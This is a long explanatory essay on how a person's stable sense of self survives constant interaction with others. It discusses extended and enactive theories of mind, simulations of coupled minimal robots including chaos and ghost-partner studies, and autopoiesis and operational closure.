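# How a stable sense of self is maintained during constant interaction with the world and other people

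## What needs explaining: a steady self in constant interaction

The sense of self is a person's feeling of being a particular subject, distinct from other people and much the same from one day to the next. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers study it but disagree about what produces it. It is hard to explain partly because people are rarely free of outside influence. They move, look and talk in response to things and to each other, and their surroundings respond in turn. A theory of the self therefore has to explain why the feeling of being a separate, continuing person persists through this constant interaction.

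Two friends cooking dinner adjust to each other as they work. The one chopping speeds up when the one at the stove reaches for the oil. In *Analyzing gaze and hand movement patterns in leader-follower interactions*, Cheng, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) mention cooking together as an everyday case of joint action, and they measured similar coordination in a tabletop task. They seated 60 people in pairs with glasses and cubes between them. The leader moved an object, and the follower had to restore the overall arrangement by moving a different one. Eye trackers and gloves with touch sensors recorded when each person looked and grasped. Players' eyes usually reached an object before their hands did, and leaders also looked ahead to what their partners would do next.

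Conversation also links people's bodies and moods. *Interpersonal coordination in communication* reports that gaze, head movement, pitch and loudness became coordinated between people who were talking, as did pupil size, even after the researchers had corrected for brightness. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, Marx, Sachs and colleagues (2025) had 104 people talk in pairs about recent events that had made them angry, happy or sad. All three emotions spread, according to the listeners' own reports. Only joy showed clearly on the listeners' faces, so facial expression is probably not the main channel. Marx and colleagues point out that empathy requires a person to tell her own feelings from someone else's, but catching an emotion does not. A cook who turns gloomy along with her friend may not know where the gloom came from, but neither is confused about which of the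 two she is.

### Embodied, enactive and extended theories

On the traditional view in cognitive science, everything essential to thinking happens in the brain, and the environment only supplies inputs. Three families of theories oppose this view, and the dispute depends on the difference between causing a process and being part of it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on these theories illustrates the difference with a car. A car needs fuel to run but is still a car without it, whereas the motor is part of what makes it a car. Philosophers call the motor's kind of contribution "constitution".

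Embodied theories hold that the body contributes to cognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes a wide-ranging research programme whose claims differ in strength. Weak versions place cognition in the brain but hold, for example, that understanding the verb "kick" involves brain areas that also serve the foot. Strong versions count the body's build and processes as part of cognition. The shape of an animal's head partly determines what it perceives. Human eyes face forward, so their fields of view overlap across roughly 135 degrees, which gives people good depth perception over a wide area. A horse sees almost all the way round itself, but its fields of view overlap by only 65 to 80 degrees.

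Enactive theories start from action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, as their founding text. Enactivists emphasise sensorimotor coupling, the loop in which movement changes what a person senses and what she senses changes how she moves. Their favourite evidence comes from a device that turns a camera's picture into touch on the skin or tongue. After some hours of practice, blind users could recognise the shape of a table and the chairs around it, but only if they controlled the camera. Enactivists also connect mind with life. *The body social* (Kyselo, 2014) describes the idea that an organism has to keep producing its own identity from materials it takes from the world, and that it falls apart if it stops.

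Extended theories hold that cognition can include the use of tools outside the body. In the standard example, from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), a man called Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as another visitor would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for the other visitor, so the address counts as one of his beliefs even before he looks it up. This applies only if the notebook is reliably available and he trusts what it contains. Some philosophers argue that the self extends along with the mind.

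Otto can look like a special case, an ordinary brain-bound mind with an unusual attachment. The dynamical view removes that impression. It treats cognition as a process spanning brain, body and environment, and describes the process with equations of change over time. Its central notion is coupling: two systems are coupled when the state of each continuously affects how the other changes. If *x* is the state of one cook and *y* the state of the other, then

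d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *y*) and d*y*/d*t* = *g*(*x*, *y*).

The rate at which each cook's state changes depends on the states of both cooks. A radio in the same kitchen may set the pace of their stirring, but nothing they do alters the broadcast, so the radio's equation has no term for the cooks. This one-way influence is called driving.

Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013), in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, use this difference to limit what may count as part of a mind. An outside influence qualifies only if it also depends on the activity of the system it affects, so the friend could qualify but the radio could not. Critics reply that being coupled to a mind is different from being part of one. The three researchers tried to meet this objection with a simulation of two very simple agents. Their larger claim is that explanation should begin with interaction. Extended-mind theorists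 in the line of Clark and Chalmers begin with a mind in the head and then look for exceptions, such as tool use. On the dynamical view, cognition was never only in the head, because it is a relation between an agent and her surroundings, and interaction is its default condition in evolution, child development and everyday behaviour.

### The question of 2013

That starting point creates a problem that the brain-bound view never had. If exchange with the world and with other people partly makes up the mind, we might expect a person's sense of who she is to shift whenever her company changes. Froese and colleagues raise this problem for their own position near the end of the paper. They grant that the everyday intuition that each mind belongs to one body is partly right, since that is how things seem from the inside most of the time. They write that the real challenge for the dynamical view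 is to explain "how our relatively stable sense of self is maintained" during continuous sensorimotor and social extension.

The passage describes the self's stability as *relative*. Interaction does not always transform and dissolve a person's identity, "unlike for some people with schizophrenia". Stability is therefore a matter of degree and can fail, so a satisfactory theory must allow the self to dissolve in some cases but not in all.

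Froese and colleagues also suggest one candidate explanation, endogenous activity, which is neural activity that the nervous system generates itself and that no current stimulus evokes. They single out endogenous processes that permit "a temporary decoupling from ongoing interactions". Decoupling here means that current sensing, acting or social contact temporarily has less influence on brain activity. It doesn't require physical separation, such as Otto leaving his notebook on a bus. A cook who drifts into a memory while still stirring is decoupled in this sense. Froese and colleagues offered no mechanism or test for the proposal in that paper, and the simulation has no bearing on it because its agents have no sense of self to keep stable.

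### Which self, and what kind of stability

The question here is why people feel that they remain the same person over time. It is easy to confuse with an older question in metaphysics, which is what makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another time. The two can have different answers. Someone who wakes from an operation feeling like a stranger to herself has not been replaced by anyone, and a perfect copy of her, if one were possible, would presumably feel that it had lived her life. Psychologists can study the feeling without settling the metaphysics. For example, Davis, Tippett and Addis (2026), in *Towards a comprehensive understanding of the processes underlying phenomenological continuity*, review what makes people feel continuous and leave open whether any lasting "experiencer" stands behind the feeling. Newen (2018), in *The Embodied Self, the Pattern Theory of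 Self, and the Predictive Mind*, thinks philosophers have kept the two debates too far apart, because the self that feels hungry and the person with rights and duties are the same being. He may well be right, but there are still two separate questions to ask about that being.

The word "self" also has more than one sense. Gallagher (2000), in *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, a review that many later writers follow, distinguishes a minimal self from a narrative self. The minimal self is the immediate sense of being the subject of one's experience, body and actions, and it does not extend over time. A person who scalds her hand knows the pain is hers without having to work it out or remember anything. The narrative self is the self as she understands it through memories, traits and a life story, including the stories other people tell about her. Schechtman (2026), in *Defending the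 narrative self*, argues that people have to learn to be narrative selves. Parents go over the day's events with small children and connect one event to the next, until the children can do it alone. If so, the narrative self develops through interaction with other people, even though that interaction seems to threaten it.

Both notions are disputed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on the self notes that some philosophers deny that experience contains any minimal self, and Schechtman is answering critics who think that life stories falsify the lives they describe. The two notions also do not fully explain self-continuity, the feeling of being the same person over time. The minimal self cannot produce this feeling alone, because by definition it covers only the present moment. The narrative self can, but the cook can feel that she is the person who lit the stove ten minutes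 ago without thinking about her life story. Davis and colleagues therefore separate the continuity of a person's self-concept and biography from the more direct experience of oneself as extended in time.

Researchers often measure self-continuity by asking people how similar or connected they feel to their past or future selves, sometimes using pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees. These methods capture what people conclude on reflection. Other studies use interviews or behavioural tasks to study the less reflective part of self-continuity, and Davis and colleagues caution that any one measure captures only one aspect of it.

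### Three demands on an explanation

An answer to the 2013 question must meet three demands, which are worth keeping separate because a mechanism that meets one may not help meet the others.

**Boundary.** At any moment, a person must be able to tell her own thoughts, feelings and body from those of the people she is dealing with. Emotional contagion shows that she sometimes fails, at least with moods. Kyselo describes a dilemma this requirement poses for enactive theories. If social interaction makes the individual what she is, she risks dissolving into it, but if her body alone sets her apart, she becomes an isolated organism and other people become merely part of her surroundings. Kyselo answers that a human self is a back and forth between distinguishing oneself from others and taking part with them. This describes well what a boundary would have to do, but leaves open what in the brain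 or body does it.

**Continuity.** A person has to feel like the same person over time, even as place, company and mood change. Remembering the past only partly explains this. Davis and colleagues cite studies in which people with severe memory loss, from Alzheimer's disease or damage to the hippocampus, were as likely as healthy people to say that they were fundamentally the same person as before. Other patients seem stuck in the present, and a good explanation should cover both outcomes.

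**Recovery.** People can become so absorbed in an activity that they stop thinking about themselves. A cook making a sauce or a singer in a choir may go several minutes this way, until someone says her name. Vogeley, Wünsche and Jording (2026), in *The social self*, observe that people constantly shift between reflecting on themselves and engaging with others. They also cite a proposal that a person needs two tendencies at once, one to fall into synchrony with others and one to move out of it and act independently. Temporary decoupling is most obviously useful here, since it could end the absorption. But recovery also requires a sense of self to return to. Someone in dreamless sleep is well shielded from her surroundings and, as far as anyone can tell, has no sense of self until she wakes. An explanation by decoupling therefore has to add what the person comes back to, and why it is much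 the same each time.

### Two short answers

Some readers will suspect that the theories that raise this problem also create it. They could dismiss it by saying that the self is in the brain, where interaction cannot threaten it. Even Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences, unlike beliefs, may be determined internally, and the feeling of being someone is surely an experience. One could then accept that Otto's notebook is part of his memory but hold that his sense of self is inside his head. Clark and Chalmers also see some merit in the idea that the brain, perhaps with the body, is the package of basic resources a person takes everywhere, while notebooks and friends are not always there.

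Even if the felt self is in the brain, its location does not guarantee that it is stable. The brain itself changes when a friend's mood spreads or a partner reaches for the oil, and a process can be entirely internal yet very unsteady, as an epileptic seizure is. A defender of this answer still has to explain which features of brain activity hold steady while others change with the conversation, and how the brain distinguishes what it generates from what reaches it from outside. The defender also has to explain the failures in schizophrenia, since those patients' selves are in their brains as much as anyone else's. The defender is then looking for much the same thing as Froese and colleagues, who also point to the brain's own activity. They still disagree about whether that activity could maintain a stable self without a body and other people.

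The other response is to call the steady self an illusion. Buddhist philosophers have long held that the self is a useful fiction, and Daniel Dennett defended a modern version of this view. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has made the most detailed case in recent cognitive science. He argues that the brain builds a model of the organism it belongs to, and that people mistake the content of this model for an actual self, when no such thing exists. As evidence, he cites experiments in which the model goes wrong, such as the rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that an artificial hand is their own. He also argues that if the brain and its self-model explain everything about self-consciousness, there is no need to add a self.

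Newen replies that a person's experience of a table is also a construct of her brain, yet nobody concludes that there is no table. Newen also argues that the word "I" cannot refer to the model, because a person who says "I am hungry" does not mean that some content in her brain is hungry. Finally, Newen points out that a large part of the brain is permanently busy representing the self, which would be unlikely to have evolved if the representation were radically wrong. The first two points are strong, though they show only that "I" refers to something real, most likely the living organism, which is less than many people mean by a self. The evolutionary argument is weaker, because a representation can be useful without being accurate. It also relies on an overlap between the brain's resting activity and regions involved in thinking about oneself, and those regions may be doing other things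 as well.

Whether the self exists hardly matters for the question of 2013. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that many arguments against the self target the idea of an independent and fundamental substance, and the feeling of stability does not depend on such a substance. Even if the steady self is an illusion, it lasts through decades of conversation and changing company, and it usually returns after an evening absorbed in music. Metzinger's self-model would have to keep roughly the same content through all of that, even though a few minutes of the rubber hand illusion are enough to alter part of it.

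## How interaction changes what a nervous system does

A steady sense of self is puzzling only if interaction deeply changes the nervous system, rather than just supplying it with information. Froese and colleagues argued for such a change with a simulation of two very simple robots. When the robots interact, the nervous system of each does something it could not do alone.

### Two robots with one neuron each

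The robots are discs that move on an endless, empty plane. Each has a motor on either side and emits a constant sound from its centre. Two sensors near the front detect sound from the other robot but do not respond to the robot's own. Sound weakens with the square of the distance, and a robot's body muffles any sound that passes through it, so the two sensors usually give different readings, which depend on where the other robot is. Robots that collide swap velocities for an instant, like billiard balls of equal weight, but they have no sense of touch.

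A small network of artificial neurons links the sensors to the motors. The smallest version has only one neuron, which obeys the equation

τ d*s*/d*t* = −*s* + *w*σ(*s* + θ) + *I*.

Here *s* is the neuron's activation and *I* is the input from the sensors. The term −*s* pulls the activation back towards zero. The middle term is the neuron's feedback to itself. In that term, σ is an S-shaped function that turns any activation into an output between 0 and 1, θ shifts the curve sideways, and *w* sets the strength of the feedback. The constant τ determines how slowly the neuron reacts. The neuron's output drives one motor forwards or backwards, while the other motor runs at a constant speed.

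Froese and colleagues set these values with an evolutionary algorithm, a search procedure that repeatedly copies the more successful candidates with small random changes. They started with 100 random candidate networks that had three neurons per robot. Each candidate controlled both robots in ten trials from different starting positions, and it scored well if the robots approached each other quickly and stayed close. After a few hundred generations, the robots found each other from any starting position. The researchers then disconnected the third neuron and ran the algorithm for a few dozen more generations until the behaviour returned, and afterwards did the same with the second. To their surprise, robots with only one neuron could still find each other, spiralling towards each other until they collided.

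### Why a single neuron must settle

When no sound reaches the neuron, its rate of change depends only on its present activation, *s*. At any given value, *s* can therefore only rise, only fall or stay the same. It cannot oscillate, because it would have to pass through the same value once while rising and once while falling. The activation therefore moves in one direction until it reaches a fixed point, where the rate of change is zero. UC San Diego's lecture notes *Dynamical Systems* derive this for smooth one-variable systems, except those whose variable runs round a circle. Some such systems grow without limit, but the neuron cannot, because its feedback is limited and the −*s* term always pulls it back.

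A system with two variables can also oscillate regularly, because its state is a point on a plane and the point's path can close into a loop. But the path can never cross itself, because the state at the crossing would have two different futures. A path that stays within a limited area must therefore come to rest, approach a repeating loop or, in special cases, circulate among fixed points.

With three variables, a path can pass over or under its own earlier course, so it can wander forever in a limited space without repeating itself. This makes chaos possible, meaning activity that follows fixed rules but never repeats and is very sensitive to where it starts. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem makes the argument about the plane exact and rules out chaos in smooth systems with fewer than three variables.

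The Lyapunov exponent measures the sensitivity. Imagine starting the same system twice, with a tiny gap *d*₀ between the two starting states. For as long as the gap stays small, its size after time *t* is roughly

*d*(*t*) ≈ *d*₀e^(λ*t*),

where λ is the exponent. If λ is negative, the two runs converge and the small difference at the start stops mattering. If it is positive, they separate exponentially, and a tiny error in measuring the starting state soon ruins any forecast. A system with several variables has several exponents, and researchers look at the largest one for evidence of chaos.

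### What happened when the robots interacted

Froese and colleagues ran the pair of robots for 3,000 units of time, ten times as long as a trial during evolution, and analysed the activity of one robot's neuron. The largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.091, so a small gap between two nearby states would double about every 7.6 units of time. When the neuron was isolated, the exponent was −0.414, so a gap would halve in less than two units, and the activation quickly settled at a fixed point.

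They also estimated the activity's embedding dimension, which is roughly the number of variables needed to reproduce it. The method plots the neuron's activation against its own earlier values. If the plot has too few dimensions, states that are far apart look like neighbours, so the analyst adds dimensions until these false neighbours separate. This neuron needed three. Random noise can also look complicated, so the researchers applied a test of determinism on which a perfectly rule-governed series scores 1. The neuron scored 0.93, and they attributed the shortfall to the computer advancing time in small steps.

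The extra variables come from the robots' bodies. Each robot's sensor readings depend on the distance between the two robots and on the direction of each from the other. Those three quantities and the two neurons make five variables, each of which influences others. A single robot near a fixed loudspeaker would already have three: its neuron, its distance from the loudspeaker and the loudspeaker's direction. So a social partner is not mathematically necessary, and Froese and colleagues accept that their argument applies equally to an agent in a complex physical environment.

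A system with enough variables can be chaotic but need not be. When the researchers removed collisions, so that the robots could pass through each other, the activity matched the original run until about 175 time units in, when the robots had first collided. After that, although the robots were still coupled by sound, they drifted together until one lay exactly on top of the other, and both neurons settled at fixed points. Froese and colleagues take this result as support for the related idea that the mind is embodied.

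When two robots collide, they swap velocities abruptly, so the pair is not a smooth system. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem applies only to smooth systems, and those that change in jumps can be chaotic with fewer than three variables. We therefore cannot infer from the chaos alone that three variables were at work, and must rely on the estimated embedding dimension instead. The more important contrast with the isolated neuron still holds, because the neuron is a smooth system and can only settle.

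It is unclear how typical this pair is, because Froese and colleagues did not search the possible networks systematically. They do not expect every pair of coupled one-neuron robots to become chaotic. They present the simulation as proof that such a change is possible, and they accept that some activity in real brains comes mainly from the brain itself.

### Does coupling make something part of a mind?

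In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa press the objection that the simulation was meant to answer. They open with a joke about Clark's extended mind, suggesting that if asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, Clark would answer, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They call inferring that something is part of a cognitive process because it is coupled to one the coupling-constitution fallacy. Someone could carry a rock everywhere, use it often and trust it completely, and the rock would not become part of her memory. Similarly, nerve cells trigger muscle contractions by releasing chemicals, but the release is not part of the contraction.

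They think that whether something belongs to a cognitive process depends on what kind of process it is, so a theory of extended minds needs a "mark of the cognitive". The mark they propose is content that does not derive from convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people have agreed that it does, but a thought about a tree needs no such agreement to be about a tree. They admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind and treats the fallacy and the missing mark as separate criticisms. They need separate answers, and the simulation addresses only the fallacy.

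Froese and colleagues begin their reply with the philosopher Anthony Chemero's claim that the inference is a fallacy only when the coupling is linear. In a linear system, the effects of different causes add up, so an analyst can work out each contribution separately. In a nonlinear system, the effect of one part depends on the state of the others. The robots are coupled nonlinearly, and their chaos cannot be divided into the neuron's contribution and its partner's. Since the neuron could not produce such activity alone, they conclude that the interaction partly constitutes that activity.

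The chaos alone cannot support that conclusion. A thermometer in chaotic weather gives chaotic readings, even though it doesn't affect the weather. Two thermometers that start at different readings in the same air will soon agree, so the instrument itself adds no chaos. A one-variable system no longer has to settle when something outside influences it, even if that influence is regular. In an example from UC San Diego, the outside influence follows a sine wave and the system oscillates with it.

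A harder test would be to record the input to one robot's neuron during a run, disconnect the neuron, reset it to its original activation and play the recording back. The neuron's equation has exactly one solution for a given starting activation and input, so its activity would be the same as before, including the exponent of 0.091 and the three dimensions, even though the neuron no longer affected its input. No measurement of the neuron's activity alone could distinguish the two cases.

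The argument therefore depends on mutual influence, which Froese and colleagues require of anything that counts as part of a mind. In earlier work, Randall Beer made a two-neuron network chaotic, with an exponent of 0.023, by driving it with a regular rhythm. The requirement excludes that rhythm because the network did not influence it in return. Froese and colleagues' own robots influence each other, since one robot's movement changes the sound the other picks up, which changes how the other moves and so the sound that returns to the first. The requirement comes from enactive theory, where it is part of the idea of operational closure, a network whose processes all enable one another.

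Mutual influence still doesn't seem to be enough to make one thing part of another. The Moon raises tides on the Earth, and the tides slowly push the Moon into a wider orbit. This influence is mutual and nonlinear, but nobody counts the Moon as part of the sea. We can say that the Moon and the sea belong to a larger system, which produces the tides. The simulation supports the same kind of claim about the robots, because explaining why one neuron behaves as it does requires studying the pair. It does not show that the pair has a mind, or that one robot is part of the other's mind. By Adams and Aizawa's standard, the robots may have no cognition to extend.

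Unlike a robot or a notebook, a friend has thoughts with content of their own, so Adams and Aizawa have no reason to deny that she is thinking. They would deny only that her thinking is part of someone else's. But if a friend can alter the kind of activity a person's brain produces, the person's sense of self has to withstand that alteration, whether the friend counts as a cause of the person's thinking or as part of it.

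### Partners that do not respond

In a practical counterpart to the thought experiment with the recording, Candadai, Setzler and colleagues (2019, *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics*) replaced one robot of a pair with a "ghost" that repeated that robot's movements from an earlier trial. The ghost was an equally complicated stimulus but did not respond to the live robot.

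Their robots had two connected neurons each and could vary the loudness of their own sound. Evolution did not reward them for finding each other. It rewarded only high neural entropy, a measure of how evenly a network's activity spreads over its possible states. To calculate it, a researcher divides the range of possible activity into *N* small regions and finds the fraction *p*ᵢ of the time that the activity spends in each region:

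*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *N*.

The result is 0 if the activity never leaves one region and 1 if it visits all of them equally often.

Candadai and colleagues ran the search 100 times, each time with 96 candidates over 500 generations. Robots that evolved in pairs reached higher entropy than robots that evolved alone. The best pairs coordinated their movements towards and away from each other, although coordination was not part of the score. In one of the best pairs, the two robots scored 0.7568 and 0.8763. When one became a ghost, the other's score dropped to 0.4712. Most live robots lost entropy in this test, and those that had scored highest with a responsive partner tended to lose more.

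The ghost test removes less of the interaction than playing a recording straight into a neuron. A live robot can still move closer to the ghost or turn away from it, so its movements still affect what it senses. Only the partner's response is missing. The drop in entropy therefore suggests that a responsive partner contributes something that a moving source of sound does not. But these robots had evolved with responsive partners and met an unresponsive one only in the test, so they may have done badly simply because they had never adapted to it.

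In *Levels of Coupling in Dyadic Interaction*, Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and Froese (2020) tested this possibility by evolving robots with a ghost from the start. They compared two-way coupling, in which both partners respond, with one-way coupling to a ghost and with no coupling. They also gave each robot a third neuron, since a three-neuron network could in principle be chaotic on its own. They ran the evolutionary search 100 times for interacting pairs, 10 times for robots with a ghost and 10 times for isolated robots, with up to 2,000 generations per run.

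Isolated robots again had lower entropy than interacting ones, despite the extra neuron. In the best interactive run, a robot that moved in a complicated pattern with a live partner went round in circles when it met a ghost. The researchers had to start it at a new angle relative to the ghost, because a deterministic robot given the same start and the same stimulus repeats its earlier behaviour exactly, whether or not anyone is responding.

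Unexpectedly, the robots that had evolved with a ghost had significantly higher neural entropy than the interacting robots, which contradicts any simple claim that mutual interaction produces the most complex neural activity. But the interacting robots' movements were the most varied, as measured by how unpredictably their heading changed. A rich stimulus was apparently enough to produce complex neural activity without a responsive partner, but not equally varied movement.

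The comparison gave the robots that evolved with the ghost one advantage. Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues took the ghost from the best of the 100 interactive runs and used the same recordings throughout, so these robots evolved with an unusually rich stimulus that never changed. The interacting robots evolved with whatever partners their own runs produced. It would be useful to know how the ghost-trained robots performed with an unfamiliar recording.

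In *Shrunken Social Brains?* (2021), Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues compared social robots that had two neurons with solitary robots that had three. They found no significant difference in neural entropy (*p* = 0.79), but with only ten runs in each group, this does not establish that the entropy was equal. The embedding dimension is more informative. When a two-neuron robot interacted with its partner, its neural activity had more than two dimensions on average. When the researchers cut the same robot off from its partner, the average fell below two, the maximum its own network allowed.

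Candadai and colleagues had already found something similar. When they switched off the sensors of robots that had evolved in pairs, the robots' entropy fell below that of robots that had evolved alone. Apparently, a network that has adapted to a partner can rely on that partner for complexity and have little of its own. This makes the stability of the self harder to explain. If people's brains worked the same way, people would lose part of themselves whenever they were alone, so something these networks lack would have to keep the self stable.

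High entropy scores also need to be interpreted with caution, because a network that fired at random would come close to the maximum. A high score shows that activity is varied, but not that it is organised or useful. Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues justify using entropy partly by citing studies that link it with better performance and with consciousness, but they acknowledge that it does not measure how specialised parts of a brain work together.

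### Cutting the loop between movement and sensing

Aguilera, Bedia and Barandiaran (2016), in *Extended Neural Metastability in an Embodied Model of Sensorimotor Coupling*, studied a robot whose nervous system changes with experience. It has no partner, only two kinds of light to approach. Three oscillators control it, each standing for the rhythm of a large group of neurons. The phase θᵢ of an oscillator, which is its position in its cycle, changes according to

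dθᵢ/d*t* = ωᵢ + *I*ᵢ + Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ).

Each oscillator has its own pace ωᵢ, receives sensory input *I*ᵢ and adjusts to the others through connections of strength *K*ᵢⱼ. These strengths change when the oscillators drift too far from the phase relations that evolution has set for them.

Aguilera and colleagues evolved robots over 500 generations to approach a steady light and ignore a blinking one. They then gave the best robot a series of choices between two equally bright lights. It approached the same kind of light for several trials in a row before switching to the other. They compared this "situated" robot with a "passively-coupled" copy that received a recording of the situated robot's sensory input. Unlike a robot with a ghost, the copy could not change what it sensed by moving, so the whole sensorimotor loop was gone.

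To compare the situated robot with its passive copy, the researchers described each moment by ten yes-or-no values: three for the oscillators, six for the connections between them and one for the light the robot reached. They called a state metastable if it occurred more often than every state that differed from it in a single value. The system tends to linger in such states. The situated robot had 17.2 of them on average and the passive copy had 13.1. For the oscillators and connections alone, the figures were 13 and 11.

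The neural comparison is more informative because it shows that the loop affected the nervous system itself. The larger totals are harder to interpret because adding a value to any description can create new peaks of this kind. Adding behaviour as the tenth value raised the count for the passive copy too, though by less. Aguilera and colleagues still take the larger totals as evidence that some metastable states belong to brain, body and environment together.

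They also compared the frequencies of the different states with Zipf's law, under which the second most common state occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. Researchers often treat this pattern as a sign that a system is near a boundary between order and disorder. The situated robot followed Zipf's law more closely, with a divergence of 0.141 against 0.381 for the copy. These figures barely varied over 100 simulations, but all of the simulations used the same evolved robot with different starting conditions, so they provide little evidence about how other robots would behave.

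Aguilera and colleagues' most relevant result for the self is that, in the situated robot, behaviour influenced the oscillators quickly, while the connections influenced behaviour slowly. They measured influence by how far the past of one part of the system helped to predict the future of another. Over six trials, the connections gradually accumulated information about which light the robot would approach at the end. In the passive copy, they accumulated none. Some of this difference follows from the design, because the copy's connections cannot affect which light it senses next. The situated robot nevertheless shows how a system can respond to every change in its surroundings and still keep a habit. Its fast activity follows the lights, while its slower connections preserve a preference from one trial to the next.

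Aguilera and colleagues go further and suggest that this difference in timing lets the robot set itself apart from its environment as an autonomous unit. "Unit" here describes a pattern of influence that an observer can calculate, which does not imply that the robot registers any difference between itself and the lights.

### No measure of a self

In these simulations, the researchers measured exponents, dimensions, entropies and the frequencies of states, but not a sense of self or any proxy for one. A robot could score highly on all of these measures and still be unable to distinguish its own activity from its partner's. In the 2013 simulation and in that of Candadai and colleagues, the robots did not even need to make that distinction, because they could not sense their own sound. Two people singing together each hear a mixture of both voices and have to know which one is theirs.

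The 2013 simulation also cannot test the proposal that the brain's own activity helps keep the self stable, because its neurons have no activity of their own. Without a partner, a neuron settles at a constant value until new input arrives. The program also keeps the robot's body and neuron intact whatever happens to the robot, whereas an organism has to maintain itself.

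## How a system keeps its own organisation while open to the world

Enactive theorists base their account of identity on the fact that an organism must keep rebuilding itself with material from outside. They hold that an organism's identity lies in its organisation, meaning the way its processes depend on one another, which can stay the same while the material changes. On this view, openness to the world does not threaten an organism's identity, because the organism would soon lose that identity if it were sealed off from its surroundings.

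### Systems that produce themselves

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of self-production autopoiesis, and the cell is the standard example. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, describe its central loop, in which reactions inside the cell build and repair the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reactions' catalysts from drifting away. By keeping this loop going, the cell produces its own boundary, which doesn't depend on an observer to define it.

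A thermostat also holds a temperature steady, but it doesn't build or repair itself, and a person sets its target. Tornadoes are harder to classify. Stapleton and Froese (2016), in *The Enactive Philosophy of Embodiment*, suggest that a tornado only rearranges air that is already there, whereas a cell makes new components. They call this a useful rule of thumb but admit that the matter is not quite so simple.

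### Which processes belong to the system

Varela later extended the idea beyond chemistry to nervous and immune systems, using the more general notion of operational closure, in which every process in a network both enables and is enabled by others. In *The Enactive Approach* (2012), Di Paolo and Thompson give a practical test for enabling. Changing the setting on an air conditioner makes the room warmer or cooler, but the machine still regulates the temperature. Unplugging it stops the regulation. The power supply is therefore an enabling condition, while the setting is only an influence, which doesn't count towards closure.

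A highly simplified plant cell shows how the test sorts processes. The cell makes sugar (A), uses the sugar to build proteins (B), and uses the proteins to repair the machinery it needs to make more sugar (C). Sunlight (D) powers the first step, and the repairs give off waste heat (E).

| Process | What enables it | What it enables | Part of the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: making sugar | C and D | B | Yes |
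| B: building proteins | A | C | Yes |
| C: repairing the cell | B | A and E | Yes |
| D: sunlight | Nothing in the cell | A | No |
| E: waste heat | C | Nothing in the cell | No |

According to Froese and colleagues, a process belongs to a system only if it enables at least one other process in the system and is enabled by at least one other. A plant cell needs sunlight as much as it needs any of its own reactions, but sunlight is not part of the cell because the sun would shine without the plant. Necessity alone therefore does not make something part of a system. Waste heat is also excluded, because nothing in the cell would stop if the heat vanished.

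The rule is slightly too loose, because it counts a blood donor, a transfusion and the patient who receives it as one network. The donor's body enables the transfusion, and the transfusion enables the patient's metabolism, but the donor doesn't depend on the patient. To exclude such cases, we have to require that every process depends on every other, directly or through a chain. Kiverstein and Rietveld's definition, on which the processes "recursively depend on each other", can be read in this stricter way. A, B and C meet the stricter requirement.

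### Running down and staying within limits

Closure can also be trivial. Di Paolo and Thompson mention grids of simulated cells in which each cell stays at equilibrium only because its neighbours do. The dependencies form a closed network, but nothing in it is at risk. They therefore add a second condition, precariousness, which means that each process would stop or run down without the network. A process is not precarious if outside support could keep it going after the rest of the network had gone. Enactive theorists call a system that meets both conditions autonomous. Each of its parts tends to fail and lasts only because the others keep it going, so the system needs a constant supply of energy and matter to stay as it is.

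In *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (2023), Beer and Di Paolo distinguish three kinds of fragility within the idea of precariousness and illustrate them with the glider, a small pattern in the Game of Life. In this computer simulation, squares on a grid switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. The glider re-forms one square further along every four steps, though some arrangements of neighbouring squares can destroy it. The squares stay in place, but as different ones switch on, viewers see a single object moving across the screen.

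Stapleton and Froese point out that a precarious, self-producing system might last for as long as its surroundings happened to supply what it needed, without doing anything to secure it. Adaptivity is the further ability to register whether current changes are pushing the system towards the limits of what it can survive, and to act accordingly. Bacteria provide some evidence that simple organisms have this ability. Di Paolo and Thompson report that some species ignore substances they can't digest, even when those substances excite their sensors in the same way as food. Biologists had long assumed that bacteria swim towards certain chemicals whatever the state of their metabolism.

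The limits an organism must stay within to survive can change. Kiverstein and Rietveld describe a patient who takes slowly rising doses of a poisonous drug for a life-threatening illness, until she tolerates an amount that would harm most people and can't live without the drug. Her exchange with the world has changed what she needs, but she is still the same organism. A theory of the stable self has to explain this pattern, though the example shows it only for metabolism.

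### Adding a second person

Suppose two people are sailing a small boat across an ocean, and one keeps watch while the other sleeps. Let A, B and C now be processes in one of the sailors, where A is her sleep and C is her turn on watch, and let F be her companion's watch. F enables A, because she can't sleep with nobody on deck. C enables F, because her companion could not stay awake for his watches if she never took hers. So F has an arrow coming in from her network and an arrow going back into it, as A, B and C do, and it also passes the stricter test. The rule that excluded sunlight therefore includes her companion's watch in the same system as her sleep.

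Froese and colleagues would not object to this, because they distinguish an organism's spatial boundary from the limits of its organisation. They think closure can extend into the environment as long as the dependence is mutual. That supports their case for extended minds, but it makes closure a poor explanation of why the sailor feels like one person rather than half of a crew.

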